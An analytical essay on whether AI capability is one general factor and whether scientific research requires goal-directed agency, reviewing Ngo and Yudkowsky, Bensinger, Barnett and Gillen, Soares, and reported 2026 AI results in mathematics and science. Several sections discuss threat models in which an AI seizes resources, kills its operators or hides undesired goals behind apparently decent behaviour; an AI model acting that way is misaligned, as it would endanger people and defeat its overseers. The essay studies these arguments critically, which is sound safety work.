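Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability number, C. They gave each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and predicted scores with the formula

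score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability exceeds the difficulty by 2 and the slope is 1, it should score 88%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model, and that they used one for simplicity.

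Other researchers used a statistical procedure to find the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts, and found a general factor and a smaller one for language and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found only one factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the strongest general factor of these studies, but used few models. The research group Epoch AI used a broader set of tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and found a weaker general factor.

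| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation due to the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |

In humans the figure is typically 40% to 60%, so AI models can look even more general than people. Much of this apparent generality comes from progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, so scores on all the tests tend to rise together. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own comparison of benchmarks, in which the median correlation was 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics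 and coding.

The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to test batteries that don't cover all the relevant abilities. A battery of similar tests will almost automatically produce a strong general factor.

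### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI also looked for patterns in the scores that the general factor didn't explain, and found one of borderline statistical significance. Models high on this second factor were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranking models all came from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. Ho and colleagues found similar signs of specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

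Krakauer's results bear more directly on science. After he removed the general factor, scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions, and scores on school arithmetic still correlated with scores on short programming tasks. But models that were unusually good at the arithmetic for their general level tended to be unusually bad at the science questions. He concludes that models have specialised abilities which the general factor hides.

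Some of this is an artefact of the way Krakauer removes the general factor. The five tests count almost equally towards that factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, so if one is high, others must be low. This alone would give the remainders an average correlation of about −1/4, even if no ability traded off against another, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The groupings could still be real. The link between mathematics and science also weakened sharply among models released from April to September 2024, but he had only a handful of models from each period.

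### Why the scores can't settle it

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

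Suppose physics and chemistry draw on entirely separate abilities, but a company puts equal effort into each. Its next three models might score 40, 60 and 80 in both subjects. The scores would be perfectly correlated and one factor would explain all the variation, even though training a model only on physics would not have improved its chemistry.

Psychologists have argued about g, the general factor in intelligence test scores, for similar reasons. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can arise just because tests draw on some of the same skills. If there are ten unrelated skills that vary equally, and each test draws equally on six of them, any two tests must share at least two skills. Their scores will then have a correlation of at least 2/6, or about 0.33, even though there is no general ability. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions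 of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that AI researchers are repeating this dispute. Those who think intelligence is one universal capacity see steady improvement across benchmarks as progress towards it, while those who think there are many kinds see separate improvements on separate tasks.

The data also leave out Ngo's best examples, AlphaGo and the protein-folding programs, because they can't take a test written in English. These studies therefore include only systems that are already fairly general. Most of the tests also have known answers, unlike original research, so a factor that predicts exam results across the sciences may not predict the ability to make new discoveries in them.

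We also can't assume that tasks that are easy for people are easy for AI. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in humans but not in AI. This is compatible with the general factor, since a model can score well on every benchmark and still fail at individual problems that look easy.

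Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees stronger evidence in the money developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they would need less of this data if one ability improved everything. But developers might buy such data even if training on it also helped with other tasks. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that their training hadn't covered and see whether the general factor predicted their scores. Outsiders would find this difficult because they don't know what the training covered.

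In a contingent world, where the sciences don't all draw on one general ability, a laboratory might still not get a model that is good only at chemistry. Companies could keep paying to improve every ability at once, and a general model might still be the best one on sale for chemistry. But a company could leave out the training that makes a model good at breaking into computers without making it worse at chemistry. In a deep world, where one general ability underlies both skills, a model that was better at chemistry would also be better at breaking into computers.

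## Whether doing science requires pursuing goals in the world

Whether the sciences all draw on one ability is a separate question from whether doing science makes a system pursue goals. A system could know every science and pursue no goals. Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI, which would only estimate probabilities, to be such a system. Even if one ability underlies both chemistry and computer intrusion, a model with that ability might do neither until somebody asked it to.

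Defenders of the classic arguments think doing science requires pursuing goals in the world, because scientific knowledge isn't enough. A scientist also has to decide which questions to ask, design experiments and change course when they fail.

### Effort and insight

In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed two models of scientific discovery that Ngo had proposed. In the first, discovery takes active effort, and a scientist has to be very goal-directed in choosing and testing hypotheses. In the second, discovery depends mostly on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences in the world. For example, a chemist may see at a glance that a molecule will fall apart, without wanting anything to happen to it.

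Yudkowsky said that the first model is true and the second is false. He thinks insight looks disconnected from goals only because we can't see the machinery that produces it. In the same way, one battery and one timing mechanism drive both the minute hand and the second hand of a watch, though someone who has never looked inside might think the hands move for unrelated reasons. He also said that insights come to people who were looking in nonrandom places, and that those who didn't plan where to look were relying on intuitions formed through past success and failure. Similarly, adults can walk without planning their steps only because they learned from falling over as babies.

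This explains where good intuitions come from, but a system can have good intuitions without pursuing anything. Suppose developers train a model on a million chemical reactions, some of which worked. It may learn to suggest reactions that work without having any preference about whether anyone tries them. The developers had a goal, and the training process searched for a model that served it, but the model doesn't have to repeat that search each time it answers.

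Yudkowsky accepted something like this for parts of a system. He agreed with Ngo that the visual cortex mostly recognises patterns and may do very little searching. But he added that no animal is only a visual cortex, since a cat, for example, also has to catch the mouse.

Ngo thought his first model was probably more accurate for human scientists, but perhaps only because evolution had done so little to adapt humans to science. Evolution adapted us much more to physical activity, where the second model may fit better. A coach can tell a player what to practise, but the player does almost all the work, by practising until their intuitions improve. If AI could do science the way a player learns a sport, people might do the part of the work that needs goals, as a coach does.

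Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for the hardest inventions. He thought that whoever invented nanotechnology would have to be willing to throw away the generalisations behind their earlier answers, and even their earlier questions. The inventor would also need to represent the problem in new ways, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. Developers couldn't train these skills in directly, because simulating a billion practice examples would take too much computation. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, has neither the necessary concepts nor the machinery to invent them.

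Ngo found this fairly persuasive but expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems, such as training one to supply the missing simulations. Yudkowsky answered that if there are too few examples to train the first system, there are also too few to train a second one to produce more. That is true if both need the same examples, but a simulator might learn from small cases that are easy to produce and then handle larger ones.

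He also asked why a system powerful enough to invent nanotechnology wouldn't notice that the world contains humans. It probably would, but noticing them doesn't give it a goal that involves them. He conceded that he couldn't absolutely rule out a skilful scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour.

### A plan drawn at random

Yudkowsky also made an argument that doesn't depend on how the system thinks. Ngo had asked why a planning system couldn't choose plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without trying to achieve anything. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for water that isn't wet. A plan is a path to some outcome, so he argued that planning involves pursuing outcomes, whatever system does it. He suggested imagining a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind, that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips.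 Whether killing the programmers leads to more paperclips is a fact about the world, so the machine could output actions that kill them without having a motive.

Bensinger made this argument more explicit in his 2023 essay for MIRI. He defines a plan as any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a hard-to-reach state, and he counts thoughts and written text as actions. His example of a hard goal is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which is a software copy of a human brain. Suppose we draw a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve this goal, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

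One reason is that succeeding at something so hard usually means gaining knowledge and technology that could be used to do many other dangerous things. His other reasons apply instrumental convergence to the plans themselves, since a plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and removing people. He allows that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not, and concludes that the danger is "in the task itself".

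One commenter on the MIRI essay couldn't see why lethal plans would dominate, even if plans were drawn at random. Harmful steps may make a plan more likely to work, but they also make it longer. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of being drawn, and the instructions for seizing resources and removing people add ten digits. Lethal plans would then be drawn about a thousandth as often as harmless ones. If one harmless plan in a million works and one lethal plan in a hundred does, about 91% of the working plans drawn will be lethal. If only one lethal plan in ten thousand works, the share falls to about 9%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so Bensinger's "very probably" is a guess.

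A more important objection is that nobody builds AI by drawing plans at random. Bensinger says that current methods will produce systems more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he grants in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He means that plans in ordinary life are safe because they are weak or because humans made them, and he expects AI plans to be neither weak nor human. Training on human writing doesn't reassure him, since a system doesn't have to be human to predict humans, any more than it has to be a cloud to predict clouds.

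Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied that training is nothing like picking at random among all the networks that score well. He added that human plans don't look like random ones either, although evolution and learning produced the people who make them. A defender of the essay answered that training still picks at random, only with a bias towards certain kinds of network, and that Pope would have to show that this bias makes disaster less likely. Pope answered that we can describe any process as a random draw with some bias. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to say what the bias is and how it differs from the bias in human learning.

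Pope is right about this, and the defender then suggested a more plausible version of the argument. In this version, human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than people's plans differ from each other, and instrumental convergence makes that difference dangerous. But this argument depends on what training puts into a system, and no longer derives the danger from the task alone. Critics can answer it by pointing to all the human culture in the training data. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that AIs with alien motivations might still be reliable enough in new situations, although relying on this with AIs smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous.

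Bensinger's argument also applies much less to research that doesn't aim to change the world. If we draw at random from all the valid proofs of a theorem, we get a proof, probably a short one, and the draw does no harm. If we draw instead from all the plans that would *lead to* someone having a proof, we might get one that begins by seizing every computer on Earth. Only the second draw selects for an effect on the world, even though the theorem is the same. If the danger is in the task, as Bensinger says, then it matters a great deal which of these tasks developers set.

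### Barnett and Gillen on hard tasks

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) give the most detailed argument that useful science requires changing the world. They wrote the report at MIRI but speak only for themselves. It concerns AI that could do research on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They don't assume that the AI is superintelligent, and they accept that AI can safely do some useful work, such as writing fairly simple code.

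They call a task hard if it has four features. Very few of the possible sequences of actions succeed. The task requires things the AI's training didn't cover, and it takes a wide range of skills. It is also outcome-oriented, meaning that we can describe the result we want but not the steps that lead to it. Working out how to bake a cake, for instance, is more outcome-oriented than following a recipe. For cancer, we can only ask for a treatment that removes the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

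The argument from these features to goals depends mostly on obstacles. The designer of a fusion rocket may discover that the steel is bad and have to renegotiate with the supplier or find a new one. If a project has 20 stages and any of ten obstacles can arise at each, there are 10^20 possible histories, far too many to prepare for one by one. It is easier for a system to keep the desired result in view and work out a response to each obstacle as it arises. Barnett and Gillen conclude that we can predict such a system's behaviour by assuming that it picks actions to reach the result, at least approximately. If it has overcome a hundred obstacles, it will probably overcome the next one of a similar kind.

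They also define the difference between an outcome and a constraint mathematically. Leaving out some details, the definitions are

outcome: I(actions; success | later state) ≈ 0

constraint: I(later state; success | actions) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another, given what comes after the vertical bar. A cure is an outcome because, once we know that a patient is well and free of cancer, learning which drug the system chose adds no information about whether it succeeded. A rule never to lie to patients is a constraint because, once we know everything the system said, learning how the patients fared adds no information about whether it kept the rule.

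By these definitions, proving a theorem looks more like obeying a constraint than achieving an outcome, because nothing that happens after the proof is written can affect whether it is valid. Yet Barnett and Gillen include the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries, among their examples of large scientific projects. They suggest that a mathematical AI would have to explain complicated results to people, and might need to invent new concepts to do so. Explaining a result well does depend on its effect on readers, but a computer can check a formal proof that no human understands.

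Barnett and Gillen also argue that new science requires learning new facts and skills, and that people can't direct all of this learning without slowing it down badly. They give the example of an assistant that does four hours of research each time someone asks. Suppose a researcher works 12 hours a day and wants to be 30 times as productive. The assistant must then do 360 hours of work a day, or 90 tasks, so the researcher has to think of a new task every 8 minutes. The researcher would soon let the assistant choose its own tasks.

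### Is research like chess?

In an online discussion of the report, one critic replied that scientific research is more like chess. A chess program searches hard for winning moves, but it doesn't resist being switched off, because it only considers moves on the board. Developers could likewise reward a system for producing good theories and designs, by standards that don't depend on what happens afterwards. The critic thought that an AI that *designs* a fusion rocket from general principles probably isn't dangerous, though one that has to *build* the rocket is. The critic also expected training to find the simpler solution, so a system wouldn't learn to predict how its answers will change the world if it could solve the problem without doing so.

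Barnett and Gillen answered that science usually involves measurements, experiments and repeated attempts. Existing simulations aren't good enough to design a working fusion rocket, so somebody would have to run tests. People also judge research partly by whether it helps with their own projects, so an AI trained on their judgements has to think about people. A system also can't recognise a good rocket design without considering what would happen to the rocket. Otherwise it might choose a design that fails because the metal is too weak.

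The critic conceded that a system that automated all of science, including the experiments, would be dangerous. Barnett and Gillen agreed that a safe system for science is possible in principle, and that we can define what counts as a solution in formal proof without mentioning the future. But they thought the most valuable problems are different. For example, developers only know how to define success against cancer by what happens to patients.

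One possible loophole remained. The AI could count a design as good if imaginary engineers in an imaginary world could build it and the rocket would fly. It would have to know about metal but would gain nothing by influencing real engineers. Drexler's rule for scoring medical advice uses the same idea. The critic agreed that this was roughly the proposal, and warned against making the imaginary world too realistic. For example, a simulation for designing a fusion reactor shouldn't include detailed political opponents who might stop the reactor from being built.

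In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo had proposed a similar system, a planner that solves whatever situation someone describes without trying to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer. But training might not produce exactly such a planner, and a plan that would kill its operators in an imaginary world might also kill them in the real one. As with Scientist AI, a simple program could also turn the planner into an agent by giving it descriptions of the real world and carrying out its plans. Ngo hoped that training could at least get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that a system that spends 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators is lethal.

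The loophole therefore makes a system safer, but users have to keep the system in the imaginary world. The loophole also does little for tasks whose obstacles are unknown until someone meets them, because a simulation includes a problem, such as a supplier delivering bad steel, only if the person who wrote it thought of that problem.

In a later review of the report, Gillen stood by the arguments but said he now stresses that certain tasks require true beliefs about reality, whereas he used to emphasize that they require certain goals. He thinks the two claims are ultimately equivalent. The critics would accept the claim about beliefs but deny that it amounts to the claim about goals, since a system can know that a metal is weak without wanting a rocket to fly.

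### What to do after a dead end

Nate Soares makes an argument that applies even to research done only by thinking. Karnofsky, who had proposed tools as an alternative to agents, describes it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares thinks that research which advances a field depends on the same habits that make an agent dangerous, such as removing obstacles and keeping options open. A shallow imitator might learn to analyse 1,000 neurons in a network after seeing people analyse ten, but it would then have to decide for itself what to do next. A good researcher would ask what the project is for. Soares thinks it is hard to separate this question from the question of what one wants, and a system that asks itself what it wants may end up with goals its developers never intended.

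To test the argument, the two considered a training method that Karnofsky chose because it seemed fairly safe. Developers train a much larger version of GPT-3 to predict text, then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Both agreed that a perfect copy of Alice would be safe, since Alice wouldn't build a bioweapon.

Soares thinks the copy needs to learn Alice's habits of overcoming obstacles much more than it needs to learn her decency. Without those habits, the model couldn't predict her work at the edge of what anyone knows. It would only work aimlessly, perhaps analysing the first neuron again. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, so the model can predict her behaviour equally well whichever kind of person it takes her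 to be. The system will also tend to correct mistakes in the useful habits, because it can notice that it is getting nowhere, but nothing similar corrects mistakes in its decency.

Soares was about 85% confident in his view. Karnofsky thought the problem was possible but much less likely, at least under some training methods.

A researcher who commented on Karnofsky's post gave a real example of the habit Soares has in mind. The researcher spent several weeks trying to prove a mathematical claim, became convinced it was false, and then went back and asked what the claim had been for. The same thing happens over hours or minutes whenever a promising approach fails. But a comment on the post also argues that this habit is less central to research than Soares thinks. On that view, the slow part is finding useful, correct pieces of a theory among an enormous number of possibilities, and replacing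 the parts that were wrong is fairly quick. This is closer to Ngo's second model, in which insight limits discovery.

The example shows that even pure mathematics involves goals of a sort. A mathematician who gives up on one intermediate result looks for another that would help prove the same theorem. But if someone else chose the theorem, a system proving it doesn't need to ask what the theorem is for. Soares's argument is much stronger when nobody has fixed the question, because a system that has to choose its own questions needs some standard for what is worth finding out.

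### Five kinds of research

Yudkowsky himself thought science was more dangerous to automate than theorem proving, partly because it requires forming hypotheses about the physical world. He also pointed out that people have to judge the results, because a machine can't check them, and that the system often has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions whose effects will distinguish between hypotheses. He allowed that a system that only interpreted data it hadn't helped collect, such as measurements from a particle collider, might be less dangerous than one that did active science.

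These reasons apply to some research tasks much more than to others. The entries below are rough because each task has easier and harder versions.

| Task | How long feedback takes | Can anyone check the result at once? | Action needed in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | Seconds to hours, if the proof is formal | Yes, a program can check every step | None beyond computing |
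| Predicting a structure, such as a protein's shape | None for known structures, often months for new ones | Only against structures that people have already measured | Little, if other people make the measurements |
| Choosing a research question | Years | No, experts can only say whether it looks promising | None to choose it, much to find out whether it was a good choice |
| Running a laboratory programme | Hours for one experiment, years for the whole programme | Single measurements yes, the programme no | A great deal: equipment, supplies, staff and money |
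| Designing a new technology | Minutes in a simulator, months or years with a prototype | Only as far as the simulator is accurate | Little for a design on paper, much for one that has to work |

The comparison with chess fits proving theorems best and predicting structures nearly as well. Developers can score millions of attempts against a proof checker or a collection of measured structures, and reasoning about anything other than the problem does not improve a system's score. The system could still learn to exploit a fault in the checker, but having suppliers or political influence would not raise its score.

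Barnett and Gillen's argument fits the laboratory programme best. Deliveries arrive late, machines break and results contradict the theory behind the next experiment. A system that runs the laboratory for years has to keep working towards a distant result, and more money and equipment would nearly always help. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the pressure to acquire them because, as a commenter on the MIRI essay pointed out, a centrifuge that needs an hour to run will still need an hour. Suppose a project takes 500 hours of thinking and 500 hours of running machines, one after the other. If AI makes the thinking 30 times faster, the project still takes about 517 hours, which is less than twice as fast. To go much faster, the system would have to run many experiments at once, which means getting more machines.

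The same calculation weakens Barnett and Gillen's case against keeping people in charge. If the machines limit how fast the project moves, a researcher doesn't have to think of a new task every 8 minutes, and pausing to approve the next experiment delays the project little. The problem they describe is worst for research that is almost entirely thinking, where the system also has the least need to act in the world.

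Choosing a research question is a difficult case for both sides. It requires no action in the world, so it seems as safe as writing a proof, but developers can't quickly score the choice. Rewarding either eventual discoveries or experts' approval risks the same steering and persuasion that could arise in the hospital's cancer project. People can avoid this problem by choosing the questions themselves, as Ngo's coach does.

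Designing a technology can require pursuing goals in the world, but it doesn't always. A system that improves a turbine blade inside an accurate simulator is similar to the chess program. If the simulator is poor, somebody has to build prototypes and learn from their failures, which makes the work more like the laboratory programme. Better simulators would therefore move some engineering from the dangerous kind of task to the safer kind.

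Even if this is right, Yudkowsky thinks the safer tasks won't be enough. He believes humanity will survive only if someone uses AI for a pivotal act, meaning an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. He told Ngo that if a formal proof could do this, he would immediately make AI for mathematics his priority, but he knew of no proof or analysis of existing data that could. Barnett and Gillen likewise know of no way to stop careless developers without a powerful, aligned AI. But this argument about what humanity needs to survive doesn't show that an AI that proves theorems must have goals. A laboratory that wants a proof can get one without a pivotal act, though other developers may still build more dangerous systems.

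### Knowledge without a motive

A system with no goals can still give dangerous knowledge to people who have them. If it predicts which mutations would help a virus spread, both a vaccine maker and someone who wants to start an epidemic can use the predictions. In the text of a talk, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that this kind of danger is more basic than an AI escaping control. In his view, superintelligence would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no threat to humanity's existence. He also worries that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

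*Alignment is not all you need* takes a milder view of misuse, arguing that we can deal with most such threats with existing means, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, and can make society more resilient to many of the others, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. AI could help with this, and the most capable models might refuse harmful requests through safeguards that users couldn't remove.

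How well this works depends on the kind of knowledge. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but a vaccine takes longer to make and much longer to give to everyone. The tasks that give a system the least reason to pursue goals are not always the hardest to misuse. Predicting a virus's structure requires far less action in the world than running a laboratory, but the prediction may be more useful to a terrorist. A system that only answers questions has no aim of its own that would lead it to refuse one, so its developers have to decide who may ask and what it may answer.

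## How the predictions about AI and science have fared

When Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about scientific discovery in 2021, AI systems struggled with simple school word problems, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By late 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and produced enough results in physics and biology to compare with Ngo and Yudkowsky's expectations.

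The record is evidence about two claims. The generality claim is that a system that is good at one science will also be good at the others. The goal claim is that a system must pursue goals in the world to do science. A single result can support the generality claim and count against the goal claim.

### What each side expected

In a September 2021 write-up, Ngo predicted that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research while it was still far from general. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he also predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Shallow thinking here roughly means recognising and recombining familiar patterns rather than inventing new concepts. Ngo thought mathematics would need new techniques, but that the change from Go to mathematics would be smaller than the change from chess to Go.

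Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science, though he pointed out that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. Commenting on Ngo's write-up, he said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he was less fine with an AI designing "nanomachinery that can be built by factories built by proteins". The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

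He also doubted that language models would write good science. He was pretty sure there would be no headline about GPT-4 producing "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct". For GPT-5, which he pictured as GPT-3 with more layers and more training, his answer was still largely "nope". If people did find some way to get such papers out of shallow systems within five years, he thought, those systems would probably have learned enough shallow things to add up to something deep, and would no longer be shallow enough to be safe.

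Some of his other forecasts were bolder. He suspected that AI trained by current methods would stay below the level of a village idiot at science unless it had a lot of general intelligence. Ngo called this a strong prediction. He also expected that once AI could do some kind of thinking at all, it would soon do more of it than the whole human species could.

### Six months of mathematics

The main results of 2026 differ in how much people steered them and how quickly anyone could check them.

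| Result | System | What people contributed | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved, May | A general OpenAI model | The problem | Outside mathematicians read the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved, July | Claude Fable 5, a general model | The problem | A short calculation |
| Matrix multiplication exponent put at 9/4, October and November | An unreleased OpenAI model | The problem; most of OpenAI's October results took one prompt | Partly by computer |
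| Riemann hypothesis proved, November | Claude, a general model | Months of expert guidance | By computer, within a day |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system found, September | About 950 Claude agents | Disputed | Its function was still unknown weeks later |
| 49 of 50 physics calculations correct, October | GPT-6 Astra, a general model | Well-defined problems | Against solutions by people |

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In the best arrangement known, the number of pairs grew only slightly faster than n, and most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) reported in May that a model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin,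 a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a procedure for searching through proofs. It gave the model a collection of problems by Paul Erdős as a test, and the model solved this one with ideas from algebraic number theory. Number theorists knew the ideas well but were surprised that they applied to points in a plane.

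The Jacobian conjecture is that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map will undo it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved it with Claude Fable 5 after a colleague at the University of Chicago suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Finding the counterexample was much harder, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought brute force highly unlikely to have found it.

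In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented results on long-open problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge then said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, working alone from a generic prompt without internet access. If so, the ability wasn't limited to OpenAI's unreleased system.

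In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost 100 to 1,000 dollars. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, which is roughly 6% of the 4,000 or so it had tried. That is a remarkable rate for major open problems, but the published papers leave out more than 3,600 failures.

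One of the October papers gave a faster way to multiply large matrices. In November OpenAI released a 111-page paper with a proof that no method can be faster as the matrices grow (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). A computer has partly checked the proof. The school method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, and many researchers hoped to bring the exponent down from 3 to almost 2, but OpenAI's answer is exactly 9/4. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. For two 16-by-16 matrices, 16^(9/4) is 512, so by this bound every method needs at least 256, while the school method uses 4,096.

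A system can't prove such a bound by trying methods one at a time, because the bound covers every possible method. A lucky search might turn up a counterexample, but Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function is a complex number with real part exactly 1/2, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understand. In 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it found a new result about the zeros. Later that year, in October, an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x can therefore differ from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8), which is 10^14 when x is 10^16. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to roughly 10^8, ignoring factors that grow slowly.

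Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. By his account, he started in an easier setting and then steered Claude towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise.

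Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. There is no readable proof; a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed that the code proves the library's existing statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

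Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a mathematician at Stanford posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it. AI is now also speeding up the checking of long arguments in ordinary prose, which had been slow even for specialists.

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. People with strong forecasting records had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Yudkowsky had told Ngo to expect odd thresholds in AI, where progress suddenly speeds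 up. Ngo had expected fewer, because people would fill in whatever AI couldn't yet do. Mathematics looks more like what Yudkowsky expected, although the Riemann proof is a good example of a person filling a gap.

Williams also notes that the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. That fits Yudkowsky's forecast about quantity very well.

### Physics and biology

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under 3 dollars. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes were in the human solutions.

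These calculations have definite answers, but no program can check each step the way Lean checks a formal proof. The model's success therefore suggests that its skill extends beyond such proofs. However, people had already decided what was worth calculating and stated it precisely, and nobody had to build any apparatus, so the test leaves out two large parts of physics.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In October, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reported that the system's function was still unknown. The agents could read millions of existing sequences in a day, but learning what an enzyme does requires experiments.

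Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Anthropic's reply addresses possible copying more than possible guidance, since its own biologists could have told the agents where to look.

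The dispute matters more for the goal claim than for the generality claim. Even if people chose where to look, Claude still had to recognise an unusual enzyme system, which takes knowledge of biology. But a search that people directed closely would provide little evidence about whether AI can keep a biological project going by itself.

### Laboratories and the choice of questions

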